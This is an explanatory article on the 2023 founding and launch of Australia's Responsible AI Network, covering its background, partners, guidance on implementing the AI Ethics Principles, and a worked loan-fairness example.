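# The founding and launch of Australia's Responsible AI Network in 2023

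## Why the National AI Centre set up a network

The Responsible AI Network is a voluntary program that helps Australian businesses design, buy and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are safe, fair and accountable to the people they affect. Australia's National AI Centre, then run by the national science agency, CSIRO, launched it on 16 March 2023. Its purpose was to turn ethics principles that the Australian Government had published in 2019 into steps that a business could carry out.

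### The principles of 2019

The government wrote its eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for both businesses and public agencies. The table summarises each one, based on the summary by Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021).

| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | AI should do some good for people, society and the environment |
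| Human-centred values | AI should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves |
| Fairness | AI should be accessible and should not discriminate unfairly against people or groups |
| Privacy protection and security | AI should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure |
| Reliability and safety | AI should work dependably for its intended purpose throughout its life |
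| Transparency and explainability | People should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them, and what it is doing and why |
| Contestability | People whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it |
| Accountability | Those responsible for each stage of a system should be identifiable and answer for its results, and humans should be able to oversee it |

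Each of these principles describes a result but not how to achieve it. A bank that uses AI to sort loan applications may accept the fairness principle and still not know which groups of applicants to compare, which kind of error to count, or how large a difference between groups should stop the system from going live. To act on the principle, the bank needs a practice, meaning a concrete action such as testing for unequal error rates.

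Sanderson and colleagues at CSIRO were studying this gap before the centre existed. Between February and April 2021 they interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers who built or used AI. Each interviewee received a summary of the principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle came up, what the person did about it and what tools would help. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, fairness in 10 and human-centred values in only 3. Because interviewees picked only three or four principles each, a low count does not prove that they neglected a principle.

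The interviewees also described conflicts between goals. For instance, removing personal details from data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate, and the eight principles don't establish which should take priority. The researchers also found that principles of this kind seemed to be written more for end users than for the developers who must apply them. All the interviewees came from one research agency and were recruited by email or through a colleague, so the results may not hold for a bank or a retailer. However, they were specialists who could consult a research ethics committee, which a small company is unlikely to have.

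The government had also piloted the principles with industry. *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), published by the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, lists six participants: Commonwealth Bank of Australia, National Australia Bank, Insurance Australia Group, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI. The department promised to publish case studies so that other businesses could learn from them. But most of the six were very large companies, and case studies would do little for firms that had never heard of the principles.

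### A centre for business adoption

The department released the Action Plan in June 2021 with the stated aim of making Australia a global leader in "trusted, secure and responsible AI". It grouped the plan's measures under four headings: business adoption, talent, national challenges, and responsible and inclusive AI. The new National AI Centre came under business adoption. Its tasks were to coordinate the country's AI expertise, bring companies and researchers together, attract investment and help small and medium enterprises overcome obstacles to using AI. The department cited a 2018 survey in which 63% of businesses had difficulty knowing where to start. The ethics principles came under responsible and inclusive AI, and none of the centre's listed tasks concerned them.

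The plan already contained the reasoning that would later join the two. The department warned that distrust would remain a major barrier to adoption unless Australia limited the harms of AI, and it expected wide use of the principles to build trust. If that is right, an agency responsible for spreading AI through the economy has a practical reason to care about ethics guidance, besides any moral one.

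The government opened the centre in December 2021 inside Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research arm, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced in *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*. In a CSIRO statement (2021), Data61's director, Jon Whittle, spoke of a chance to lead the world "in ethical AI", so ethics was at least part of the discussion from the start. The centre later left CSIRO for the industry department, a move the 2024 federal Budget provided for, as iTnews reported in *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024).

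The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 2* (2021) lists $53.8 million over four years for the National AI Centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres together, as does the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Budget Review 2021–22 Index*. Government News, reporting on the opening, described a "$54 million National AI Centre", but that sum also covered the four capability centres.

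The capability centres were a separate scheme. They would give small and medium enterprises access to AI equipment, training and specialist advice, and each would focus on an application such as robotics. The federal grant page, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*, lists $44 million in funding over the same four years, with up to $11 million for each centre. The science minister, Melissa Price, gave the same figures in *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres* and said the four centres would work alongside the National AI Centre.

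Subtracting the grants from the $53.8 million reported in the press leaves about $9.8 million for the National AI Centre itself, less than a fifth of the total and roughly $2.5 million a year. This is an estimate, since the remainder may also have had to cover the cost of running the grants. CSIRO may have started the confusion by attributing the full $53.8 million to the National AI Centre in its *2021-22 Federal Budget Statement* (2021), which left out the other four centres.

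In the May 2023 Budget, two months after the network's launch, the government dropped the capability centres program and redirected its money. Small firms lost the part of the plan that would have given them equipment and advice in person. The National AI Centre, with a couple of million dollars a year, could hardly have replaced that program, but it could afford to collect guidance and pass it on.

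The centre was meant to have support beyond public money. CSIRO said in its December 2021 statement that the centre would look for foundation partners to help it grow. The two it found were the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a membership-based policy research organisation, and Google, which develops and sells AI.

### A director from the commercial side

CSIRO chose Stela Solar as the centre's first director, and she started in January 2022. She had planned to compose film music, but a job at a technology start-up led her to change her plans. She came to the centre from Microsoft in the United States, where she was global director of AI solution sales and strategy.

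In an interview with Trend (2021) for CSIRO, published when the agency announced her appointment, Solar talked mostly about connecting inventions to markets and using AI to give businesses an advantage. She also said that the countries which benefit most from AI are those with guidelines and a coordinated vision for its use, because guidelines become "the highways for trusted innovation". Her argument that rules of good conduct help companies move faster is much the same as the department's point about trust, put in more commercial terms.

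"We don't have any researchers at the National AI Centre," Solar told the Royal Society of New South Wales in *Doing AI well* (2024). CSIRO had plenty, she added, but the centre's staff spent every day with commercial organisations, finding out how they used AI and where they got stuck. She did not mind whether people called the goal ethics, trustworthiness or safety. In her experience, companies simply wanted to do AI well and found it hard to work out how. Without researchers, the centre could not develop many technical methods of its own, which helps to explain why it set up a network that could gather them from elsewhere.

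### What companies told the centre

Solar's first large project was a listening tour. Between June and October 2022 the centre held round tables with 135 organisations from industry, universities, government and the community. The hosts included Monash University, RMIT, the University of Western Australia, the start-up incubator Cicada Innovations and Data61 itself. Participants also put forward 215 requests for a wish list. In the National AI Centre's *Listening tour*, a brochure about the results, the centre boiled the discussions down to six messages:

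1. Empower industry and support small and medium enterprises. Companies wanted to know which uses of AI were worth their while, and when to build a system and when to buy one.
2. Broaden skills, opportunities and community understanding. People who knew both AI and a particular industry were scarce, and some women with AI skills struggled to return to the field after having children.
3. Accelerate commercialisation. Start-ups found their first Australian customers hard to win, and they wanted guidance on copyright, insurance and regulation.
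4. Connect the ecosystem. Businesses did not know who the country's AI experts were, so they went to people they already knew.
5. Cultivate trust. Companies said that their ability to innovate with AI depended partly on winning the trust of customers and communities.
6. Amplify strengths. Australia was good at field robotics, remote operations and computer vision, and few people in industry knew it.

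The case for the network rests mainly on the fifth message. The centre wrote that Australia had moved early with its ethics principles, but that many participants did not know about them. Participants had heard plenty about ethics and wanted concrete tools, techniques and methods as well. Publicity might fix the lack of awareness, but meeting the demand for tools requires someone to write, test or at least select usable guidance.

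Participants also had more specific problems. Companies with sound rules of their own often could not see how their suppliers handled privacy or ethics, let alone influence them. Organisations were unsure which laws applied to health care, facial recognition and autonomous systems, and who would be liable when an AI service failed. Some had put a technology leader in charge of AI strategy, and the centre described "some confusion" about how to develop and govern such a strategy. Companies also needed continuing oversight with clear responsibility, rather than a single approval at the start, because an AI system can change as its data changes.

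This evidence is limited, because the centre did not report how many participants knew the principles, and the brochure is the centre's own summary of its consultation. But people who attend a round table on AI probably know more about the subject than the average manager, and most of the host organisations had invested in responsible or ethical AI. If the principles were unfamiliar to these participants, they were probably no better known elsewhere.

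People also asked for guidance outside the discussion of trust. Small developers wanted experts to test and verify their systems in a controlled setting, and some said that uncertainty had slowed their work. Others wanted a neutral voice to lead a balanced discussion of AI. However, most of what the centre heard was about customers, skills and partners rather than responsible AI, and it had other projects for those needs.

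The brochure lists five initiatives that followed. The third is the network, which the centre describes as a central gateway where businesses can learn responsible AI practices and find curated tools and guidance. The other four are an online directory of AI providers, a LinkedIn page to publicise Australian AI, a series of reports and guides, and a program, then in development, to build small firms' understanding of AI.

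The centre also set up three think tanks to continue the listening and make recommendations. The one on responsible AI was to supply principles, tools and practices that businesses could use. The second dealt with diversity and inclusion in the AI workforce and in AI systems. The third, on AI at scale, looked for ways to help companies move from pilot projects to full production.

The centre wrote the brochure well after the tour. The brochure lists, among work already delivered, a report that CSIRO did not release until 14 March 2023, two days before the network's launch. By then the centre had settled on the network and had every reason to present it as an answer to what companies had asked for. Nothing suggests that this account is wrong, but the centre gave it in hindsight, so the brochure cannot show that the idea for the network came from the tour.

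### The survey of March 2023

*Australia's AI ecosystem momentum* (CSIRO, 2023), the report that dates the brochure, draws on research the centre commissioned from Forrester Consulting. Forrester ran two online surveys, one of 100 business and technology decision-makers with a say in their organisation's AI strategy and one of 100 people at AI providers. It also interviewed two senior decision-makers in health care and retail and two providers. The figures date from November 2022, shortly after the listening tour ended.

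Much of the report is a commercial argument for AI. Decision-makers estimated the average extra revenue from each AI initiative at $361,315 and the average time saving at 30%. They typically worked with four outside providers on a project, and only 17% used just one.

There is less evidence on risk, but it is consistent with what the centre heard on its tour. New security threats and poor data quality each worried 59% of decision-makers, and privacy was among the other leading concerns. CSIRO reported these answers for one use of AI, the analysis of customer insights, so they do not show how decision-makers viewed AI in general. Forrester also asked which capabilities were hardest to find, and the top answers were AI training (61%), data management for AI (60%) and AI governance (59%). One of the providers, the chief executive of a non-profit research institute, said in an interview that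 few tools existed to help organisations build responsible systems, which is similar to what the centre had heard at the round tables.

With 100 respondents, a figure of 59% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the sample is random. The ranking of training, data management and governance is therefore unreliable. Roughly half to two-thirds of such firms probably had trouble finding help with AI governance.

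These findings apply only to organisations that used AI or were interested in it, because the sample included none that had considered AI and rejected it. About 70% of the decision-makers worked for organisations that already used AI, 23% for organisations that planned to start within twelve months, and 7% for organisations that were interested but had no plans.

None of the decision-makers surveyed came from an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. About a third worked in organisations of 50 to 499 people, 40% in organisations of 500 to 999, and the rest in larger ones. CSIRO (2023) still wrote of the barriers facing businesses "big and small" when it publicised the report. The survey included some small AI providers, but they answered as sellers. The government had created the centre largely to help small and medium enterprises take up AI, and the round tables of 2022 are better evidence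 of what the smallest of them needed than the survey is.

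## How the network was designed and launched

Ed Husic, the federal Minister for Industry and Science, officially launched the centre's network in Sydney on 16 March 2023, at the centre's first AI Leadership Summit. *National AI Centre's Artificial Intelligence Leadership Summit* (Donnellan, 2023) reports that Husic said the network would bring together institutions, experts, companies and practitioners for the "rapid creation and sharing of responsible AI best practice".

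In *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, a preview for the news site InnovationAus, Brookes quoted Husic as saying that AI "shouldn't be seen as just a business tool" and should also benefit communities and national wellbeing. Husic thought Australia had the talent to lead in responsible AI but needed to expand it.

The heads of the centre's three think tanks, Aurelie Jacquet, Didar Zowghi and Judy Slatyer, hosted panels and workshops throughout the day on how businesses could practise responsible AI. Jacquet also chaired Australia's committee on AI standards. The podcast AI Australia recorded an episode there, *Live from the National AI Centre's AI Leadership Summit*, in which leaders from CSIRO and industry discussed the think tanks' progress and Solar talked about expanding the network across the country.

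At launch, the network consisted mainly of a group of partners, a list of subjects and an invitation to join. Much of the guidance was not yet available. Brookes reported that the centre had yet to open the online hub where businesses would find the advice, and that an event with Standards Australia would follow in April.

### Partners and pillars

In its launch release, CSIRO (2023) named nine knowledge partners, the organisations that would supply the network's expertise. All nine had someone at the summit. The table groups them by type. The descriptions of their work come mostly from *About the network*, a later page by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

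| Kind | Knowledge partner | What it brought | At the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Australian Industry Group | Links to employers in traditional and newer industries | Louise McGrath |
| Industry body | Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) | Links to technology companies | Simon Bush |
| Industry body | Tech Council of Australia | Links to the technology sector | Erika Ly |
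| Economic policy | CEDA | Work on AI and economic development | Melinda Cilento |
| Standards | Standards Australia | Knowledge of national and international standards | Adam Stingemore |
| Ethics | The Ethics Centre | Experience with ethical leadership and public debate | Simon Longstaff |
| Research | CSIRO's Data61 | Digital research and methods for building AI responsibly | Jon Whittle |
| Research | Gradient Institute | Independent, non-profit research on ethics and accountability in AI systems | Bill Simpson-Young |
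| Research | Human Technology Institute, University of Technology Sydney (UTS) | AI skills, tools and policy advice | Nicholas Davis |

The centre already had close ties to Data61 and to CEDA, one of its two foundation partners. Google, the other foundation partner, was not on the list. Technology companies still had a strong voice because two of the three industry bodies represent them. Some of those companies sell the AI that other members would be learning to buy carefully.

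CSIRO sorted the network's subject matter into six pillars: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. The launch release did not define them. Their meaning is clearer from the guidance that CSIRO later filed under each heading in CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive*, which suggests questions like these:

| Pillar | A question a business might ask | Guidance CSIRO later filed there |
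|---|---|---|
| Law | Which rules apply to our use of AI, in Australia and abroad? | A report on AI regulation that draws on interviews with AIIA members |
| Standards | What does a sound system for managing AI across the company contain? | The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Principles | What must we actually do to be fair? | A report on practices that carry out the eight AI Ethics Principles |
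| Governance | How do we keep safety in view at every stage of a product's life? | The online safety regulator's position on generative AI |
| Leadership | What do we want from AI, and how will we judge success? | A report on measuring AI by its effects on people and the planet |
| Technology | Which tools can help us find unintended bias? | A framework for comparing tools, and a review template from the software company Atlassian |

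The pillars overlap. CSIRO filed a summary of the European Union's AI Act under law and an overview of European and American AI regulation under governance, so a company with a legal question would have to look in both places. Managers could still see from the division that responsible AI involved more than engineering, since a company could have a well-tested model and no one in charge of it.

### From a partner's expertise to a member firm

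In an interview soon after the launch, ideaXme's *Stela Solar Leads A "World First in AI"*, Solar explained how the parts should fit together. Many organisations were publishing frameworks, she said, but no business was going to find them all and work out how they related. The centre would therefore collect and simplify existing guidance and commission more where something was missing, with the think tanks helping to find the gaps. The think tanks had 57 members from industry, universities, government and community organisations, and met monthly to discuss what was needed and plan the next projects.

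The partners would supply much of the content. UTS announced in *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner* that the Human Technology Institute would develop practical material and contribute its expertise. Standards Australia planned a series of workshops for 2023. In the introductory workshop, described in CSIRO's *Workshop recordings*, Jacquet, McGrath, Stingemore and the standards expert Kobi Leins spent an hour explaining why standards matter to businesses that build or use AI, and took questions from the audience. Such sessions let managers unfamiliar with technical standards hear from people who helped to write them.

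Some partners could also gain from the arrangement. On the page *Ways to work with us in RAI*, CSIRO's Data61 invites companies to join the network and also offers them joint research projects, trials of its technology and executive training. A company that came for free guidance might later become a research client.

Businesses joined as members. Brookes reported that the centre wanted them to form a community of practice and use its guidance to reach a "base level" of responsible AI. Neither the centre nor CSIRO appears to have published a test of whether a company had reached that level.

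The sign-up form was short. A copy from December 2023 or later appears in The Mail Archive's *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, a post to a technology mailing list. Applicants gave their name, email address, organisation, sector and size. They said whether the organisation used AI services, products or advice, and rated its use of AI on a five-step scale from "Exploring AI" to "Using AI to transform our business". They then ticked yes or no to joining the network and accepted CSIRO's privacy policy and legal conditions.

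The form did not require a fee, evidence of good practice or a promise to follow the AI Ethics Principles. Neither CSIRO nor any of the partners mentioned an audit, a certificate or a penalty when they announced the network. The form used the phrase "nominate to join", so the centre may have kept the right to choose among applicants, but it published no grounds for refusing or removing a member.

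Easy entry suited the small firms that the government most wanted to reach. A company with ten staff and no compliance officer could join in a few minutes, whereas an audit might have deterred it. But outsiders could learn almost nothing about a firm from its membership. A customer who knew that a lender belonged to the network could not conclude that the lender had tested its loan model, or even that anyone there had watched a workshop.

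### Solar's case

Solar argued for the network mainly on commercial grounds. She said in the launch release that no country had yet "worked out responsible AI" and that Australia had a chance to build a competitive advantage in it and take that to the world. She told Brookes that the country already had what it needed. It had written its ethics principles, put money into research on responsible AI early and set up a regulator for online safety before any other country, and Australians believed in a "fair go". She said companies now had to use that knowledge.

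CSIRO supported the commercial case with a forecast that AI would be worth $22.17 trillion to the global economy by 2030, but gave no source for the number. The forecast covers AI of every kind, so it does not measure how much business depends on responsible practice, or how much of that business Australia could win.

Solar's more immediate reason was a "wave of standards" from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which she expected to catch companies by surprise. In Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry*, Stingemore counted 17 published AI standards and 26 more in preparation, on subjects including bias and trustworthiness. Publishing all 26 would more than double the total. Standards are usually voluntary, but customers can write them into contracts, so a supplier that doesn't know about a standard might lose a tender.

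These two arguments do not fit together perfectly. International standards are open to companies everywhere, so meeting them gives an Australian firm at most a head start. A company also profits from being responsible only if buyers can tell that it is, and they can learn this from certification against a standard but could not from membership of the network. Solar told Brookes that guidance would come first, but that the network might eventually develop a more structured approach, such as a voluntary code.

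Solar made a more practical case in her 2024 talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales. She said, without naming a source, that more than 74% of organisations worldwide did not check their data for quality or bias, and that more than 65% did not check for drift, meaning changes over time in the data or in a model's behaviour. She also described a loan-approval service that the consultancy EY provides to banks. EY used a fairness tool to examine the data, found that women were at a 7% disadvantage, and used the same tool to reduce the gap to 0.3%. Solar did not explain how EY measured the gap, but the example shows the kind of check she wanted the network to spread, one that a bank can run and act on.

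Part of Solar's evidence that businesses wanted this help was weaker than the launch release made it appear. In the release, she said Australian businesses had told the centre that "understanding ethics and governance in implementing AI is lacking across organisations globally". Almost the same sentence appears in the Forrester report, which CSIRO had just published, but there it comes from the research institute's chief executive, whom Forrester interviewed as a provider of AI.

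Other people may have told the centre the same thing, but the wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely. The release seems to have presented one provider's opinion as the view of businesses in general. The chief executive also said that organisations were looking for AI providers with governance expertise, which such an institute might well offer. The 2022 round tables and the survey's figures are better evidence for the underlying claim, but they concern Australian organisations and do not show what is lacking "globally".

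### Who was missing, and what was binding

The journalist Brookes pointed out at the time that no consumer or worker groups were involved. According to his article, this was because the network would focus on businesses at first and was looking for more partners.

That is a reasonable answer for a program that trains companies, but responsible AI also concerns the people a system affects, such as the job applicant it rejects or the employee it monitors, and they may see faults that the company does not. When UTS announced its part in the network, it wrote that the costs of system failures fall on "those least able to afford them". The Ethics Centre and the Human Technology Institute could raise such concerns, and the think tanks included community organisations, but none of the nine partners had the job of representing consumers or workers.

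The second limit was enforcement. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, observed that the national AI Ethics Principles were voluntary, while New South Wales required its agencies to apply the state's principles to projects with an AI component. iTnews reported in *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* that the state's ombudsman had found that the state's own revenue office unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts between 2016 and 2019, in some cases emptying the bank accounts of vulnerable people.

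From March 2022, New South Wales agencies had to assess their AI projects, throughout each project and periodically afterwards, against five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. They also had to name senior officers responsible for the use of the system's results and for the project's outcomes, technical performance and data. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin sets out these duties in its guide, *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*. Projects worth more than $5 million, and those with substantial remaining risk, went to a review body.

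Even under these rules, agencies assessed themselves and could reject the review body's advice if they recorded their reasons. They did not have to assess widely available commercial products they used without customising them.

The comparison is also inexact because a state government can instruct its own agencies, while the centre had no power over private companies. Binding them would have required a regulator or an act of parliament. Gilbert + Tobin expected the state's rules to reach private suppliers indirectly, through questions in government tenders, which would give companies a commercial reason to seek the kind of help the network offered. Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that in August 2026 the state went further and required its agencies to follow the national AI Ethics Principles. The policy is not mandatory for suppliers, local councils or universities.

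At the launch, Nicholas Davis, co-director of the Human Technology Institute, a partner in the network, argued that guidance would not be enough. He said that the time for developing ethics principles had passed and that organisations needed practical strategies and tools to manage the regulatory, reputational and commercial risks of AI. He added that Australia's laws must be "clearly expressed and vigorously enforced". The institute believed that companies needed support and that policymakers had to keep legal protections up to date. The network could provide only the support, such as workshops on how to test for bias, and companies did not have to attend.

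### The "world-first" claim

CSIRO called the network a "world-first cross-ecosystem program". Standards Australia repeated the claim, and so did the Design Institute of Australia when it told its members about the network in *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note*. None of them compared the network with the several programs that already existed abroad.

The oldest was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that large American technology companies set up in 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, named Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as founders alongside DeepMind, and listed best practice on the ethics of AI among the partnership's aims. According to its own timeline, the organisation had launched a database of AI failures and published guidance on documenting AI systems by the end of 2021. The idea of pooling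 expertise to produce responsible AI guidance was therefore at least six years old when Husic launched the network, although the partnership was not a national program for ordinary businesses.

Singapore's government had already published a voluntary framework for AI governance, with a self-assessment guide and examples from companies. In May 2022 it added AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can use to demonstrate how their systems perform. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information announced it in *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), so AI Verify, like Australia's network, was billed as a world first. Singapore was ahead of Australia in one respect, because AI Verify gave companies test results to show their customers.

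Two programs from October 2022 came closer to the network's design. In the United Kingdom, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory opened the AI Standards Hub with government support. Smith (2022), in *Launch of the AI Standards Hub*, describes a database of standards, online courses, forums and live events for industry, regulators, universities and civil society. In India, the software industry association Nasscom and partners including Microsoft, Deloitte and IBM Research launched a responsible AI hub with tools for businesses in any sector (Gupta, *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*).

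The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana founded an earlier Responsible AI Network, RAIN-Africa, in February 2020. It linked scholars working on AI in Africa, so it shared little with the Australian program beyond its name and general aim.

Solar narrowed the claim when ideaXme asked her about it. She acknowledged that other countries had formed partnerships on responsible AI, but said the network differed by taking an "all of ecosystem approach". The claim could be true in that sense. The British hub dealt with standards, AI Verify dealt with testing, and an industry association ran the Indian hub. In the Australian network, a public agency brought together industry bodies, ethicists, researchers and a standards organisation to advise businesses on six subjects, including law and leadership. None of the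 earlier programs had quite that combination, but it is a modest first because most of the parts already existed elsewhere.

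## What the network did first, and what became of it

After the March launch, the centre still had to provide businesses with an online hub for its guidance, an April event with Standards Australia, and the workshops that Standards Australia had planned for 2023.

The hub seems to have become a set of pages on the centre's existing website. In a notice probably from mid-2023, the Design Institute of Australia told designers that they could already use free resources there, including a catalogue of responsible AI patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems in building AI systems. The recording of the opening workshop, in CSIRO's *Introduction to Standards for AI*, has no date, so it may or may not be the event the centre had planned for April.

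The series went ahead, with the introduction followed by sessions on the terminology and life cycle of AI, on responsible and inclusive AI, and on data. CSIRO says the data session was the fourth in the series and took place during AI Month, at the end of 2023.

Standards Australia had 26 more AI standards in preparation when the network launched. At least one that mattered to ordinary companies, ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI, was published in 2023. The network and Standards Australia held a webinar explaining the standard and why a company might adopt it. It is unclear how many of the others have appeared, because Standards Australia gave a total without naming them.

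Other partners ran sessions too. Gradient Institute explained how large language models work and how businesses can manage their risks, and Data61 demonstrated tools against deepfakes. National Australia Bank and the Australian Human Rights Commission presented a tool for assessing the human rights risks of AI. Of the nine founding partners, all but CEDA and The Ethics Centre supplied a host or speaker for the recorded sessions. Some sessions focused more on promoting AI than on limiting it. The Tech Council and Microsoft, which sells generative AI, covered how to speed up its adoption and how to manage the risks.

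### From eight principles to 26 practices

On 22 June 2023 the centre released *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023), which CSIRO (2023) called the network's first major publication. It sets out practices for each of the government's eight principles. All three authors worked at Gradient Institute. The copyright notice covers 2022 and 2023, so they had probably started work on it before the network existed.

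They chose three or four practices for each principle, 26 in all, and did not claim that the selection was complete.

| Principle | Practices |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Elicit potential impacts; assess impacts; set ethical objectives |
| Human-centred values | Design for human autonomy; achieve outcomes ethically; incorporate diversity |
| Fairness | Contextualise fairness; measure fairness; mitigate unfair impacts |
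| Privacy and security | Consult experts; guard against attacks; collect less personal information; consider privacy-preserving models |
| Reliability and safety | Curate datasets; conduct pilot studies; monitor and evaluate continuously |
| Transparency and explainability | Make appropriate disclosures; enable external scrutiny; offer appropriate explanations |
| Contestability | Understand the obligations; establish human review; support the people affected |
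| Accountability | Raise awareness; establish roles and responsibilities; conduct independent audits; create positive incentives |

For each practice, Reid and colleagues explain what it involves, who should do it and when, which kinds of tools exist and where good tools are missing. They divide the work among three roles. Senior directors set policy and incentives. The system owner decides what a particular AI system is for and makes sure it does that job. The development team, which may include outside suppliers, builds it. System owners have a part in 21 of the 26 practices, developers in 19 and senior directors in 9. Much of the work therefore falls to system owners, whose role is not mainly technical.

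In an impact assessment, for example, the owner and developers record how likely and how serious each harm and benefit would be, preferably before building the system. They repeat the assessment once the system is running, because people may use it in unexpected ways. Reid and colleagues point to several templates, including an online scorecard that Canada's government requires for its own systems and that people without deep expertise can use. An international standard for these assessments, ISO 42005, was still in development at the time.

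Each assessment covers only one use, so a shop that has assessed computer vision for counting stock must do a new assessment before using it to watch customers. Reid and colleagues also advise owners to compare a system with a realistic alternative, such as staff making the decisions, rather than with a perfect system.

CSIRO's scientists had described conflicts between the principles in 2021, and Reid and colleagues offer a procedure for handling them. Developers identify the trade-offs, and the system owner chooses between them because the choice is ethical rather than technical. The owner can pick one main objective and set limits for the rest, for instance by maximising profit while keeping a measure of fairness at an acceptable level. This protects people up to the limit but gives the company no reason to go further. The owner can instead weight every objective and add them up, but then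 has to decide how much profit a unit of fairness is worth. Reid and colleagues think owners often find it easier to compare several workable designs and choose one.

They acknowledge gaps in the available tools. Software for explaining AI decisions was almost all for developers, so a loan officer or a customer could understand little of its output. Most fairness tools compared averages between groups and handled classification tasks, such as approving or rejecting an application, better than recommendations. Monitoring tools tended not to account for sample size, so a worrying gap between two small groups might be due to chance. Nobody had a dependable way to tell a rejected applicant what to change to succeed next time.

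The publication came much closer than the principles had to providing the concrete tools that companies requested in 2022. But many of its resources are programming libraries, which are of little use to a ten-person firm without a data scientist. Reid and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that some published guidance assumes an ethics board or research team that smaller organisations may lack. They also expected newer tools to replace the ones they listed, but thought some of the practices would last longer.

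### Buying a system

Most small firms will buy AI rather than build it. Reid and colleagues expected many of their readers to be buyers and warned that a purchase "does not absolve them of responsibility" for how the system operates. A buyer needs to know about the system's algorithms, data and objectives, and ideally should help specify them. A buyer that simply trusts the vendor may take on risks it cannot control.

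This is sound advice, but a small customer may have trouble following it. Companies at the 2022 round tables already had little sway over their suppliers, and a published warning does not give them more. Before signing, a buyer could ask whether the product gives a confidence score with each prediction, a feature Reid and colleagues mention. With those scores, the buyer may be able to adjust unfair decisions later, even though the vendor has already fixed the model and its training data.

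### The loan example

The loan-approval example in Solar's talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales comes from EY's work with Fairlearn, a free software toolkit that Microsoft started. Microsoft staff were publicising the work while Solar was still at the company.

They did so at least three times, with a different measure each time. In 2020, Microsoft first described a pilot on mortgage data and compared how often men and women received a positive decision. Later that year, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a white paper by Microsoft and EY staff, compared error rates. *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo and Sameki, 2021) reported a gap in accuracy.

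| Account | What it compares between men and women | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Share of applicants who get a positive decision | 15.3 points | 0.43 points |
| Dudík and colleagues | Error rates (the larger of two gaps) | 8 points | 1 point |
| Minsoo and Sameki | Accuracy of the model | 7% | Under 0.5% |
| Solar | "Disadvantage" for women | 7% | 0.3% |

Minsoo and Sameki's figures are closest to Solar's, but a gap in accuracy does not necessarily mean that women were disadvantaged. A model can be less accurate for women because it wrongly rejects them or wrongly approves them, and a single accuracy figure does not show which. None of the three accounts gives 0.3%, so Solar may have been quoting a later result or misremembering this one. She also said that the system had run for a long time without AI, implying that the toolkit had exposed an old bias in ordinary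 lending, but the published accounts describe tests of machine-learning models.

Only Dudík and colleagues explain their method in full, so their study is the best one for working through the three fairness practices. They used more than 300,000 loan applications, each with 121 pieces of information, and about 8% of the applicants had defaulted. They trained a model on 70% of the applications to estimate each applicant's chance of default, then tested it on the rest. The lender would automatically reject everyone whose estimated chance was above a cut-off.

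The directors and the system owner are responsible for contextualising fairness, which needs no software. They consult experts and the people affected, then decide what would count as unfair in this system. A lender can reject someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who later defaults and is left with a damaged credit record or even bankrupted. Dudík and colleagues counted both as harms. They would call the model fair if each error were equally common among men and women, a standard known as equalised odds.

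The model's fairness score is the larger of two gaps between men and women, one in the false positive rate and the other in the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share wrongly rejected among people who would have repaid, and the false negative rate is the share wrongly approved among people who defaulted. A score of zero is ideal.

The original model rejected 35% of the men and 27% of the women who would have repaid, a gap of 8 points. It also approved 31% of the men and 37% of the women who would default, a gap of 6 points, so the score was 8, the larger of the two gaps. The model produced these gaps without ever using the applicants' sex. Reid and colleagues had this kind of result in mind when they wrote that withholding gender from a system offers "false security".

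Dudík and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the unfairness. They first gave men and women different cut-offs, which closed most of the gap but required the lender to use each applicant's sex when making the decision. That is illegal under the United States' Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They also changed the weight of different applications in the training data and retrained the model repeatedly. The lender could then use the retrained model without knowing an applicant's sex. The table shows the effect of retraining.

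| Error | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have repaid, but the model rejected them | 27% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Defaulted, but the model approved them | 37% | 31% | 32% | 33% |

Both methods cut the score from 8 points to 1, at almost no cost to the lender. Dudík and colleagues measured that cost with the plain average of the two error rates, which stayed at about 32%. Good borrowers outnumbered defaulters by 11.5 to one, so using this average means treating each default as 11.5 times as costly as a wrongly rejected customer.

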